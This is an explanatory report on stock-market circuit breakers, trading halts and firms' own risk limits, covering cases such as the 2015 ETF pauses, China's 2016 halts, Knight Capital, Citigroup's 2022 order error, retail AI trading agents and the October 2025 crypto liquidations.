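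Funds suffered more than ordinary shares partly because firms that make a market in a fund price it from the current prices of the shares inside it, and hedge by trading those shares. That morning, many of those shares had no current price. On the New York Stock Exchange, each share is opened by a designated market maker, a trading firm that commits its own money and can delay the opening when buy and sell orders are badly out of balance. By 9:40 these firms had opened only 54% of the shares, when normally 98% would have been trading by 9:35. Other shares had opened and then paused. Firms that could neither price a fund nor hedge it offered to buy less of it or stopped buying, while small investors' stop-loss orders kept arriving. The fund's price fell through its band, and the fund paused too.

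The rule applied to each security separately, so a stop that protected investors in one took away information that traders needed in another.

Missing prices do not fully explain the discounts. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, points to a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index and so holds no shares listed in New York. All the shares it holds opened on time at 9:30, yet the fund traded at as deep a discount as one that tracks the S&P 500. Wilson and colleagues use the same fund to argue that late openings were at most a secondary factor. The exchange had an interest in that conclusion because the late openings were its own, but Nadig, who had criticised its procedures, reports the same fact.

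Market makers gave the exchange other reasons for holding back, several of them familiar from 2010: automatic fail-safes that treated extreme prices as faulty data, risk limits that a person had to override, and the fear that exchanges would later cancel their trades. A new reason was that the S&P 500 was close to its 7% threshold, and a firm that bought shares just before a market-wide halt might be stuck with them for much longer than planned. The prospect of a halt was driving away buyers. The number of shares offered or sought at the best prices in SPY was 79% lower than in July.

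The pauses then slowed the recovery. At the time, bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the trading day. A fund could fall from $100 to $90 within its 10% band before 9:45, but then needed an 11% rise to recover, more than twice the width of its new 5% band. Fifty pauses occurred at 9:45, when the bands narrowed. Over 60% of the day's pauses occurred while prices were rising. One market maker described the effect as "'elevator down' at the open and 'stairs up' at 9:45." Current rules widen the bands only at the end of the day.

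Some of the firms also objected to the fixed five-minute pause. When a share reopens with far more sellers than buyers, it soon pauses again, and 79 securities went through this cycle at least five times. Wilson and colleagues recommend extending a pause until buy and sell orders balance, so that trading would restart based on liquidity rather than elapsed time. But a longer pause in a share also leaves the funds that hold it without a price for longer.

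### China, January 2016

China's circuit breaker had two thresholds on the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% fall halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the rest of the day. The rule took effect at the start of 2016, and the index crossed both thresholds on the first trading day, 4 January. It had fallen 5% soon after 1 p.m., and within about seven minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7%.

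On 7 January the same thing happened faster. The first halt came about 12 minutes after the opening. The index hit the second threshold within a minute or two of trading restarting, and the market closed before 10 a.m. after roughly a quarter of an hour of actual trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, and the index rose by about 2% the next day.

The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, in a market that had seen several falls of that size in the previous half-year. A trader who watched the market reopen at 5% down knew that one more modest drop would stop everyone from trading until the next day. The first two American thresholds are six points apart, and the second halt, like the first, lasts only 15 minutes.

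The rule may not have caused all of the selling, because investors had two other reasons to sell on 7 January. China's central bank had set a weaker exchange rate for the yuan that day, and investors expected a temporary ban on sales by large shareholders to expire that week. The authorities had acted on both by 8 January, so that day's rise is also hard to interpret. But neither reason explains why the market fell the last two percentage points so quickly on two separate days, directly after a pause meant to calm investors.

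### The magnet effect

Many economists explain those last two points by the *magnet effect*. As a halt approaches, traders sell sooner and so bring it on. Suppose that selling in a hurry costs a trader an extra 0.5% in price, and that the trader would pay 5% to avoid being stuck in a closed market. It makes sense to wait until the chance of a halt exceeds one in ten, then sell. Each such sale pushes the price down, which raises the chance of a halt for everyone still waiting. The reaction number R therefore grows as the price nears the threshold.

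Avanidhar Subrahmanyam formalized this reasoning in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). Traders in his model normally spread their orders over time, because the market absorbs two small sales more easily than one large one. If a halt might prevent them from trading later, they trade more heavily early on, which moves the price further. A rule meant to limit price swings can therefore increase them and make the price more likely to cross the threshold that triggers a halt.

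*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, finds a similar effect with a different cause, borrowing. Optimistic investors in the model borrow to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. This is safe as long as they can sell a little whenever the price drops. Once a halt closes the market they cannot sell, and any fall before it reopens could wipe them out, so they must have sold the shares they bought with borrowed money by the time the halt begins. The only buyers are pessimistic investors, so the price at the threshold has to be one they will accept. Investors anticipate this, which makes prices lower and more volatile well before the halt.

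Surprisingly, the extra volatility is greatest when the pessimists own only a small part of the market's wealth, because optimists then set the price in normal times and the drop to the pessimists' price is larger. In the basic model, however, the market closes for the rest of the trading period, which resembles China's second threshold much more than a 15-minute halt.

Both models also assume that traders would rather sell now than wait. A trader who expects a pause and then an orderly auction might prefer to wait, because the auction will attract more buyers than there are during a panic. We can't tell from theory alone which response dominates.

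### March 2020

The 2012 thresholds were first triggered in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic drove the S&P 500 down by 7% on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. According to the SEC, exchanges and regulators were already on a joint call before each halt began. Trading stopped on time in more than 9,000 shares and funds and in nearly all of about 900,000 options series. About 5,000 options trades still went through, and the exchanges cancelled them. All the shares in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and the index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days.

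People who have studied the halts disagree about whether they calmed anyone. The New York Stock Exchange argued that the halts had reduced volatility without doing harm, relying on a study by the exchanges and their industry advisers, the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The SEC reviewed that evidence before making the rule permanent. It agreed that the halts did not appear to have done harm but considered the evidence on calming "not conclusive".

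Academic studies are similarly divided. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes in trading around the halts with those in a comparison group. It finds that prices swung more just after the reopening and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but trading volume rose and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' international trade body, finds that on average returns steadied, trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased once the market reopened. The results may differ because the studies cover different stretches of time, since a market can be rough for the first few minutes and better after that. Both studies point towards buyers returning, which is the most important finding for containing a cascade.

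The evidence on the magnet effect is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the falls of March 2020 were large and sped up towards the threshold, as the theory predicts. But *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, contrary to the theory.

Acceleration is weak evidence in any case, because prices also accelerate in cascades without any threshold, as they did in 2010. On three of the four days, the halt came within about six minutes of the opening, and almost immediately on 16 March, so there was hardly any time to observe prices approaching the threshold. Much of the fall had already happened in trading before the market opened, when no market-wide halt was possible.

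Trading after the halts is evidence against a strong magnet effect in the American design. The New York Stock Exchange, quoted by the MIT centre, reports that on three of the days the market steadied near the 7% level for most of the remaining session. On 16 March it held there until noon, then fell to almost twice that loss, short of the next threshold at 13%. If that threshold had been pulling prices down, one would expect more days like 16 March.

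China remains the best case for the magnet effect, while in August 2015 the approaching halt frightened off buyers instead of hurrying sellers. China probably differed from March 2020 because traders there had more to lose from a halt. A fifteen-minute halt is an inconvenience for most investors, but being unable to trade overnight is a real danger for anyone who has borrowed, and that danger is immediate when the threshold is two percentage points away.

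Other countries have used market-wide halts more recently. Jakarta's exchange stopped trading for 30 minutes on 18 March 2025 after its index fell 5%. American tariffs then shook markets worldwide while the exchange was closed for a long holiday. Before reopening on 8 April, the exchange raised the threshold to 8%, but the index fell past it as soon as trading began. The exchange halted trading again on 28 and 29 January 2026. Seoul's exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes on 4 March 2026 after its index fell 8%, but the index finished the day down 12%. These cases show that halts do not reliably end a fall, but not how far prices would have dropped without them.

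### Price limits compared with halts

An exchange can also leave the market open and refuse trades beyond a certain price. Many Asian exchanges use such *price limits*, and American index futures have one overnight. NBC Miami explains that once S&P 500 futures are down 7%, trading stops until somebody is willing to buy at that level. Limit Up-Limit Down combines the two approaches by imposing a price limit for 15 seconds and then halting trading.

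Real markets rarely allow a clean comparison of price limits and circuit breakers, because each country uses one or the other and countries differ in many other ways. Mizuta and Yagi (2023) compared the two rules in a simulated market in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*. A thousand traders took turns placing orders for one share at a time. Each followed a fixed formula that combined the share's true value of 10,000, the recent price trend and chance. For a period, 15% of orders were mistakenly changed into sales at whatever price was available. The falling price then triggered stop-loss selling by traders who needed time to work out what the share was worth.

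Both rules used the same boundary, a set distance from the price some time earlier. The price limit raised any sell order below the boundary to the boundary price, and the halt stopped all orders for a while once the price crossed the boundary. Mizuta and Yagi tried 35 combinations of distance and time, with 100 runs of each.

When the boundary was too loose to take effect, the price fell by about 2,050, or a fifth. With the boundary set 100 below the price 10,000 steps earlier, both rules limited the average fall to 315. With it set 20 below the price 2,000 steps earlier, the average fall was 207 under the halt and 302 under the other rule.

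The difference came from leftover orders. Under a price limit, sellers who cannot go below the boundary, say 9,980, queue there. If the boundary then drops to 9,960, a second queue forms there while the first remains. When the selling ends, buyers have to fill the orders in all the queues before the price can rise. Orders in the simulation expired after 10,000 steps, so the queues built up only when the boundary moved faster than that. In a version that deleted the orders instead of moving them to the boundary, the price limit's disadvantage in the second example almost vanished.

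The simulation also confirms the arithmetic for slow declines. Either rule worked only if the price was falling faster than the distance to the boundary divided by the time window, so a slower fall did not trigger it.

Mizuta and Yagi prefer halts only for single shares that are falling because of mistaken orders. In their model, the period of mistaken selling kept running during the halt, so many mistaken orders never reached the market. The halt therefore helped partly because the cause of the fall went away by itself, which does not happen with real bad news. The simulated traders also ignored an approaching halt, so the model could not produce a magnet effect.

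American exchanges are about to use price limits without automatic halts on a much larger scale. Several planned to start trading shares through the night from 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Overnight trading made up only 0.8% of total trading in the second quarter of 2026. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands of 20% for most shares, with no automatic pause. The listing exchange can halt a share at its discretion, and that share then stays halted for the rest of the night.

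These bands stay fixed all night, so the stacked queues in Mizuta and Yagi's model should not form, but sellers could still queue at a single price. The overnight bands end at 4 a.m. and Limit Up-Limit Down starts at 9:30 a.m., so after a night of heavy selling, those sellers would face a market with no bands between those times.

### A market-wide stop for AI trading

All these rules respond to prices and apply equally to people and programs. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a central bankers' forum in June, Breeden (2026) asked whether AI trading needs its own market-wide stop in case faulty models cause a meltdown, but she did not propose one. She said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. The Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features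 of agents make them herd. Breeden also mentioned building public policy aims into the agents' objectives as a remedy.

A new halt would have to do something existing ones do not. If it stopped everyone from trading, it would differ from today's market-wide breaker mainly in its trigger, which could be based on the agents' behaviour and might act before prices had fallen 7%. It could also cover markets such as bonds and currencies, where much of the trading happens directly between firms and no exchange can pause it. If it stopped only AI agents, someone would first have to identify them. It might then remove the market's main buyers, because agents that trade well in normal times are likely to end up buying what others are selling, as well as selling themselves.

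In February, some members of the Bank of England's AI consortium asked whether AI scenarios differ from those of ordinary algorithmic trading. Others replied that AI systems are less predictable and operate at a larger scale. Members also noted that firms' systems can fail in similar ways at the same time even when the underlying models differ, so using a variety of models would not remove the need for halts.

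Members worried that a kill switch could block payments. It stops everything a system does, so if the same system handles trading and payments, stopping a firm's trading could leave it unable to pay what it owes. An exchange's pause stops only trading, and firms can still cancel orders, move money and meet their debts. A kill switch could avoid blocking payments only if the two functions were separated in advance, and an outside authority is poorly placed to know how each firm has connected them. For certain higher-risk uses, members thought it might be appropriate for firms to set predefined circuit breakers on their own systems.

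## Limits that trading firms run on their own systems

Many trading firms already have circuit breakers on their own systems, as American and European law requires. These controls can stop an order before it reaches the market, whereas an exchange's pause responds after orders have moved the price. They can also shut off one faulty program while everyone else keeps trading. But they work only if the firm has built them, set them at sensible levels and connected them to the flow of orders.

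### Between the program and the exchange

An order usually passes through several companies' systems. If the firm whose program decides to trade is not a member of the exchange, it sends the order through a broker that is. A *clearing member*, often a bank, guarantees that the firm will pay for what it buys and deliver what it sells. Each company would lose money in a different way if something went wrong, so each checks different things.

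| Control | What it stops | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Size check | A single order above a set value or number of shares | Firm and broker |
| Price check | An order priced too far from the current market | Firm and broker |
| Position limit | Orders that would take a holding past a cap | Firm and clearing member |
| Credit limit | Orders that a customer might be unable to pay for | Broker and clearing member |
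| Message-rate limit | More than a set number of orders, changes and cancellations per second | Firm and broker |
| Kill switch | All new orders, while cancelling those still open | Firm and broker |

Size and price checks apply to one order at a time, so a program that sends a million small orders at reasonable prices passes both. A message-rate limit would catch that program but not a single enormous order.

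Position limits catch a gradual build-up, provided they count orders that have not traded yet. Suppose a firm caps a holding at 10,000 shares, already owns 9,000 and sends five orders to buy 1,000 more each. If the check counts only the shares the firm owns now, each order fits under the cap and the firm may end up with 14,000.

A kill switch leaves the firm holding any shares it has already bought by mistake, and selling them may disturb the market a second time.

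Any of these controls can be a *hard block*, which a trader cannot override, or a *soft block*, a warning that the trader can dismiss.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker and market maker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning.

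The fault was in Knight's router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for a retail trading scheme that the New York Stock Exchange was launching that day. A marker on each order activated the new code, but the same marker had once activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The old function had counted the shares bought and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere, which left the function with no way to stop, and did not retest it.

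The router ran on eight servers. A technician copied the new code to seven and missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, marked orders reached the eighth server and activated the old function, which kept sending orders for shares that the customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

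Knight had several limits, but none stopped the router. One kept an order's price within 9.5% of the market price when the router received it. It did not cover these orders because they were for the opening auction and had arrived before the market opened. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million position limit. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit within the first second. But Knight had never connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

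One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. Knight had no similar stop on the router because, in its compliance review, it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what might happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

Knight's staff had two chances to stop the router, which the software could not do itself. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the router and the old function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function started running there too. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses even if nobody had diagnosed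 the fault, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

Exchange pauses did halt trading that morning in at least six shares on the New York Stock Exchange, according to Financial Advisor's *Knight Market Making Unit Had Technical Issue in Early Swings*. A note by the law firm CMS, *SEC* (2012), quotes a statement by Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, that the pauses had helped to limit the event's impact.

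The trading pauses in force at the time, forerunners of Limit Up-Limit Down, probably had little effect. By the SEC's count, 37 stocks moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. A pause required a move of 10% within five minutes in a large company's stock and 30% in most others, and the pauses did not operate during the first 15 minutes of the day. Each pause also stopped trading in only one stock, leaving Knight's router free to trade the other 153. There was no prospect of a market-wide halt, because Knight was buying and selling in similar amounts and so had little effect on the index.

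The exchange also left Knight with most of its trades. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. This was harsh on Knight, whose own share price fell 33% that day, but letting trades stand protects those who buy during a disturbance. In 2010, fear of cancellations had helped drive buyers away. Letting trades stand also gives the firm that causes a disturbance a strong reason to prevent another.

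### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London business had far more controls than Knight, and they blocked most of a much larger mistake. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the morning almost minute by minute. (The authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms.)

A trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the order screen's field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth a little over $7,600, so the basket came to about $444 billion, spread across 349 stocks.

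The trader did check the total, but in a field that depended on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system used a default price of minus one and showed minus 58 million. The trader, who expected to see 58 million, clicked "Execute".

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which removed $248 billion of orders. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all at once. One soft block applied to any basket above $100 million and might have revealed the error, but it also relied on missing market data. Its message, at the bottom of the list, said only that the system could not find the basket's value.

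No hard block applied to the basket as a whole, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. London had a hard limit of $2 billion per share, which would have let through up to $698 billion in a basket of 349 shares. Citigroup later cut the per-share limit to $250 million.

Checks in the firm's trading system blocked about another $7 billion, and $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in slices over the rest of the day. The slicing slowed the damage. While the algorithm was running, further automatic limits slowed it more by suspending 242 of the 284 remaining orders, together worth $163 billion. Most of the suspensions came from limits on message rates. These limits could not detect whether a basket was the right size, but an order this large generated enough messages to trigger them.

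A control that responded to price moves did much less, catching only eight orders. It suspended trading in a share once the price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets more volatile, and had not reviewed it since. Many self-imposed limits can stay loose in this way, because staff have an obvious reason to relax a control that keeps interrupting normal business but feel little pressure to tighten it afterwards.

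The people assigned to watch the algorithms did not stop the orders. The usual team was on leave, and its replacements, who were searching the newswires for the cause of the market's fall, did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. Another team's software filtered out most of the suspension alerts, and that team emailed about the rest at 9:31 a.m. The trader had already cancelled the orders at 9:10, after several attempts, having noticed an unexpected and growing position in another system.

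By that time, about 14 minutes after the order started, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises behaviour in British markets, puts the firm's loss at $48 million. It also records that an index of continental European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes.

Other traders' programs added to the fall, making it a cascade. In Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*, John Plassard, a director at an investment firm, blamed "all the algorithms and stops that were triggered" rather than the mistake itself. Liquidity was about a quarter below normal because of the British holiday, and Stockholm's main index dropped by as much as 8%.

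Exchanges paused individual shares this time too. *EMEA Market Structure Monthly* (2022), a newsletter from the trading firm Virtu, reports that Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges moved particular shares into auctions and that Euronext, which runs the Paris exchange and several others, also halted trading. But each exchange set its own thresholds, and none could pause the whole basket.

It is hard to say which stop ended the fall. Stockholm's low came before 9 a.m. London time, at least ten minutes before the trader cancelled the orders, so the cancellation can't have ended it. The exchange's auctions and Citigroup's own suspensions were both active by then, and buyers may have noticed that no news justified the lower prices.

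### Brakes that the law requires

Both firms were already under a legal duty to have working limits. The SEC adopted *Rule 15c3-5*, the market access rule, in November 2010, about six months after the Flash Crash. It applies to brokers and dealers that have access to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves or for customers. As the SEC's order against Knight explains, they must have controls reasonably designed to block:

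- orders that would exceed credit or capital thresholds set in advance, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole;
- orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, alone or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

The firm has to review these controls regularly, and its chief executive has to certify every year that they comply with the rule.

The European Union's version is more specific. *RTS 6*, a set of technical standards that took effect in January 2018, lists the checks that a firm using trading algorithms must apply to its orders, including price limits, maximum sizes and message limits. The firm must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on every exchange it uses. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. After a set number of repeated executions, a strategy must shut down until a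 designated person turns it back on, a control that Knight's router lacked. Brokers that give clients direct electronic access must check the clients' orders, and clearing members must set limits for the firms whose trades they guarantee.

Both rules require firms to limit themselves, so more firms adopt limits than would voluntarily, and there is some outside inspection. But the law can require a limit more easily than it can choose the right number. A threshold suitable for a large bank would never restrict a small firm, so both rules let firms set most of the numbers themselves. Knight's staff reviewed their controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. Its chief executive then certified, because of a drafting error, that the firm had "processes" to comply rather than that it complied. Citigroup had the required kinds of limits in many places, but some were far too loose. The Prudential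 Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls from 2018 on, but this did not prevent the mistake.

Regulators can punish a firm for a bad limit afterwards, but the penalties have varied widely. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). That was less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost it. Citigroup's two British fines, for breaching rules based on the same European law as RTS 6, came to about £61.6 million, more than its trading loss. Only Citigroup's fines were large enough to affect the decision of a firm that weighs the cost of a control against its own expected losses.

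### Who pays for a halt, and who benefits

That calculation can come out badly even when every firm understands the danger. As an illustration with invented numbers, take ten firms whose programs react to one another. Each can adopt a halt that costs it 3, in lost business and maintenance, and saves each of the ten firms, itself included, 1. The table gives one firm's result:

| Other firms with the halt | This firm adopts it | This firm refuses |
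|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 3 |
| All nine | 7 | 9 |

If all ten firms adopt the halt, each is 7 better off than if none did. But whatever the others do, each firm does 2 better by refusing, so if all ten follow their own interest, none adopts the halt and each gets 0.

An agreement can be worthwhile without including every firm. If four of the ten firms bind themselves to adopt the halt, they gain 1 each, and the other six gain 4 each without paying anything. A legal penalty can also get firms to adopt the halt, if a firm that refuses expects to pay more than 2. If regulators catch only one refusal in four, the fine must exceed 8.

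The market access rule addressed a similar problem. Before 2010, some American brokers let fast-trading customers send unchecked orders to exchanges under the broker's name. Checking orders took a little time, so a broker that did it risked losing customers to one that didn't. The rule required all brokers to run the checks, so none could win business by skipping them.

Firms would adopt many limits without any law, because their own mistakes can hurt them, and the example leaves out most of those losses. If a halt costs a firm 3 and saves it 10, the firm should want the halt even if nobody else benefits. One such limit is a brake on a router that can lose $460 million in 45 minutes. Brokers and clearing members have similar reasons to limit their customers, since they may have to pay when a customer cannot.

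Knight had no such brake, which suggests that a firm's fear of loss is less reliable than this reasoning implies, because a firm fears only the failures it can imagine. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Citigroup's New York desk had the block that London needed, so expense is very unlikely to have been the obstacle. In these cases, the law may help most by requiring someone to look for the gap, provided the review is done well.

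Self-interest gives owners the least reason to limit a program when it works as intended and the damage falls on others. For example, a fund's profitable sale may push down prices and trigger selling elsewhere. Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor the order checks in RTS 6 would normally block such a sale if the fund can deliver the shares and the orders look reasonable.

Fear of loss can also lead firms to adopt limits that do harm. In the reverse of the example, a firm that halts gains 1 and each of the other nine firms loses 1. A firm that normally buys what others sell is in roughly this position when it withdraws as prices fall, as many did in 2010. Each firm gains by halting, whatever the others do, but when all ten halt, each is 8 worse off than if none had. A law requiring every firm to have a sensitive automatic halt would make this outcome more likely.

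### Limits that force sales

A halting buyer takes away support from a falling market. Some other risk limits go further and require the firm to sell.

*Value at risk*, a common measure of a bank's exposure, is the loss the bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. Suppose a trading desk has a value-at-risk limit of $10 million, and prices typically vary by 1% a day. Under the usual bell-curve assumption, a one-in-a-hundred loss is about 2.3% of the position, so the desk can hold about $430 million of shares. If daily variation doubles to 2%, the same position breaches the limit, and the desk must sell half of it, even if it has lost no money and considers the shares cheap.

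Selling when prices start to vary more is prudent for one desk, but *Endogenous Risk* (2003), by the economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin, explains why it can be dangerous when many desks do it. A risk model assumes that the bank's own trades don't affect how much prices vary. But if banks use similar models, a rise in variation leads them all to sell at the same time. Their sales make prices vary more, which leads them to sell again.

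Danielsson and Shin compare this to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed alarmingly when it opened in 2000. When the bridge moved sideways, pedestrians adjusted their stance to keep their balance. Because they all felt the same movement, they adjusted in step and made the bridge sway further. Testing the bridge with one pedestrian at a time would not have revealed this problem.

Removing limits would not necessarily make banks safer, since a bank that ignores rising risk can fail and start a cascade of its own. Forced selling stays small if only a few desks have to sell, or if pension funds and other buyers without such limits are ready to step in. The danger comes when firms with similar limits hold much of the market and most possible buyers face the same constraint.

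Borrowing makes the loop stronger. Suppose a fund owns shares worth $100, bought with $80 of borrowed money and $20 of its own, and its lender lets it hold shares worth at most five times its own money. If the shares fall by 4%, they are worth $96 and the fund's own money shrinks to $16, so it now holds six times its own money. The lender makes a *margin call*, a demand that the fund add money or reduce its borrowing. A fund with no spare cash has to sell $16 of shares, a sixth of its holdings, to get back to five times.

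This gives a reaction number, R, for price falls. At a ratio of five, a 1% fall forces funds to sell roughly 4% of their holdings. If selling 1% of the holdings lowers the price by 0.2%, the forced sales cause a further fall of 0.8%, so R is 0.8 and an initial fall of 1% grows to about 5%. If there are fewer buyers and the same sale lowers the price by 0.3%, R is 1.2 and each round of selling causes a larger fall than the last. Each fall also shrinks the funds' own money, so they keep selling at prices their own sales have helped to lower.

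Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, simulated how such selling spreads from one share to others. In their model, funds borrow from a bank to buy shares, and many funds own some of the same ones. When a margin call forces a fund to sell, its orders enter a simulated exchange where algorithmic traders respond to them. A sale lowers the price more when fewer buyers remain, so it can do much more damage during a crash than before one. Most earlier models of this kind used a fixed formula for how far each sale moves the price. A crash spreads from one share to another when a fund that has lost money on the first has to sell the second.

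The danger to the system depended strongly on how the traders behaved, how the funds managed their borrowing and which shares they had in common, so the results do not support a simple rule about how funds should invest. When funds' holdings overlapped heavily, spreading each fund's money over more shares did not consistently speed up or slow down the contagion. A likely reason is that a diversified fund suffers less from any one share's fall but pushes down the prices of more shares when it has to sell. In some circumstances, greater overlap between funds made the system more stable, which surprised the researchers.

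Paulin and colleagues also measured the time available for regulators to intervene once distress started spreading. They concluded that precautions may work better than reacting afterwards. The model leaves out some ways real distress might spread, such as through derivatives and trading on several exchanges. It is also a simulation, and its timings are less persuasive than the mechanism.

A fund can keep its normal borrowing below its lender's limit. If the lender lets it hold up to five times its own money, a fund that normally holds four times can absorb a fall of about 6% before it has to sell anything. A fund can also set a fixed cap on its positions that applies in calm markets too, so that a rise in price variation does not suddenly tighten the cap. Both precautions cost the fund some profit in good years, while much of the benefit goes to others who own the same shares, so the incentive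 problem arises here too.

Replacing the forced sale with a halt would spare the market an extra sale, but the lender would risk the price continuing to fall until the shares no longer cover the loan. Lenders insist on forced sales to protect themselves from this risk, and if the law took that protection away, they would probably lend less or charge more.

### AI agents in retail accounts

AI trading agents became available to retail users in 2026, so LLM agents are now subject to controls designed for brokers and professional firms. The rules do not exempt an order because a language model chose it. The European definition of algorithmic trading, which the FCA quotes in its Citigroup notice, covers trading in which a computer algorithm determines details such as whether to trade, when and at what price, with little or no human intervention. An agent that picks shares and places the orders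 itself fits that definition.

Whether the agent must have a kill switch depends on who runs it. An investment firm that runs one for its customers is itself trading by algorithm, so RTS 6 requires the firm to test and monitor the agent and to have a kill switch. A customer who connects a personal agent to an ordinary brokerage account is not an investment firm and has none of these duties. The checks for clients with direct electronic access usually don't apply either, because those clients must control the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market.

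In the United States, the market access rule covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker, so the broker's limits apply to a customer's agent as they would to the customer. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits, so neither the customer nor the agent can switch them off. These limits give much stronger protection than an instruction telling the agent to stop after losing 5%, which the agent may misread or forget. But retail brokers often send orders to a wholesaler instead of an exchange, as other brokers did with the orders that set off Knight's router. A company that does not know which orders came from agents may then make the last check before the orders reach the market.

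These limits should work when only one agent malfunctions. Credit or size checks should stop it from trying to buy a million shares with $5,000, and duplicate checks should stop it from repeating one order hundreds of times.

Firms' own limits are poorly suited to many agents doing the same reasonable thing at once. If 280,000 customers each have $5,000 in shares, and their agents respond to the same headline by selling everything, the sales come to $1.4 billion, as much as Citigroup sold by mistake. Each customer owns the shares, each order is small and none is a duplicate. The broker takes on little credit risk, so even its firm-wide limit may not stop the sales. A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped Citigroup's order, but no one adds up the orders of unrelated customers, especially across several brokers.

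A broker could act as a referee on its own platform by slowing its customers' agents when their combined orders lean heavily in one direction. If prices were falling, it would need to slow only the agents that were selling and leave the buyers alone. The broker would then have to explain to customers why they could not sell, even though most of the benefit would go to people who trade elsewhere.

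## The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025: many venues and no common pause

A broker that slows its own customers' agents leaves everyone else free to sell. Crypto trading has this problem worldwide, because the same coins trade day and night on venues in many countries and each venue can halt trading only on its own platform. As prices fell on 10 October 2025, the venues' programs forcibly closed about $19 billion of customers' positions within a day, the largest such event on record.

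### Perpetual futures and automatic liquidation

Most of those positions were *perpetual futures*, contracts that follow a coin's price and, unlike ordinary futures, never expire. A trader with a *long* position gains when the price rises, and one with a *short* position gains when it falls. Regular payments between the two sides encourage trades that keep the contract's price close to the coin's. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that centralised exchanges handled $58.5 trillion of perpetuals trading in 2024, more than three times their trading in the coins themselves.

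The main attraction is leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it. Some venues allow 125 times, compared with about 10 to 15 times for index futures in Chicago. Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 as collateral and takes a long position of $10,000. A 10% fall in price uses up the deposit, and any further fall leaves the trader owing money that the venue may never collect. The venue's software therefore *liquidates* the position earlier, say after a 9% fall, by selling it in the market.

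Such a sale works like a stop-loss that the venue imposes on its customer. It resembles the forced selling by funds that breach their lenders' limits, but the leverage is often much higher. A 5% fall wipes out a trader with 20 times leverage, and a 10% fall wipes out a trader with 10 times leverage, so forced sales at one price can push the market down to the price that triggers more.

### The evening of 10 October

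Crypto prices had risen for months before the crash, and open positions in Bitcoin futures and options exceeded $100 billion, according to Cryptonewz (2026). Loke's *What Is October 10th?* identifies President Trump's announcement of 100% tariffs on Chinese imports as the trigger.

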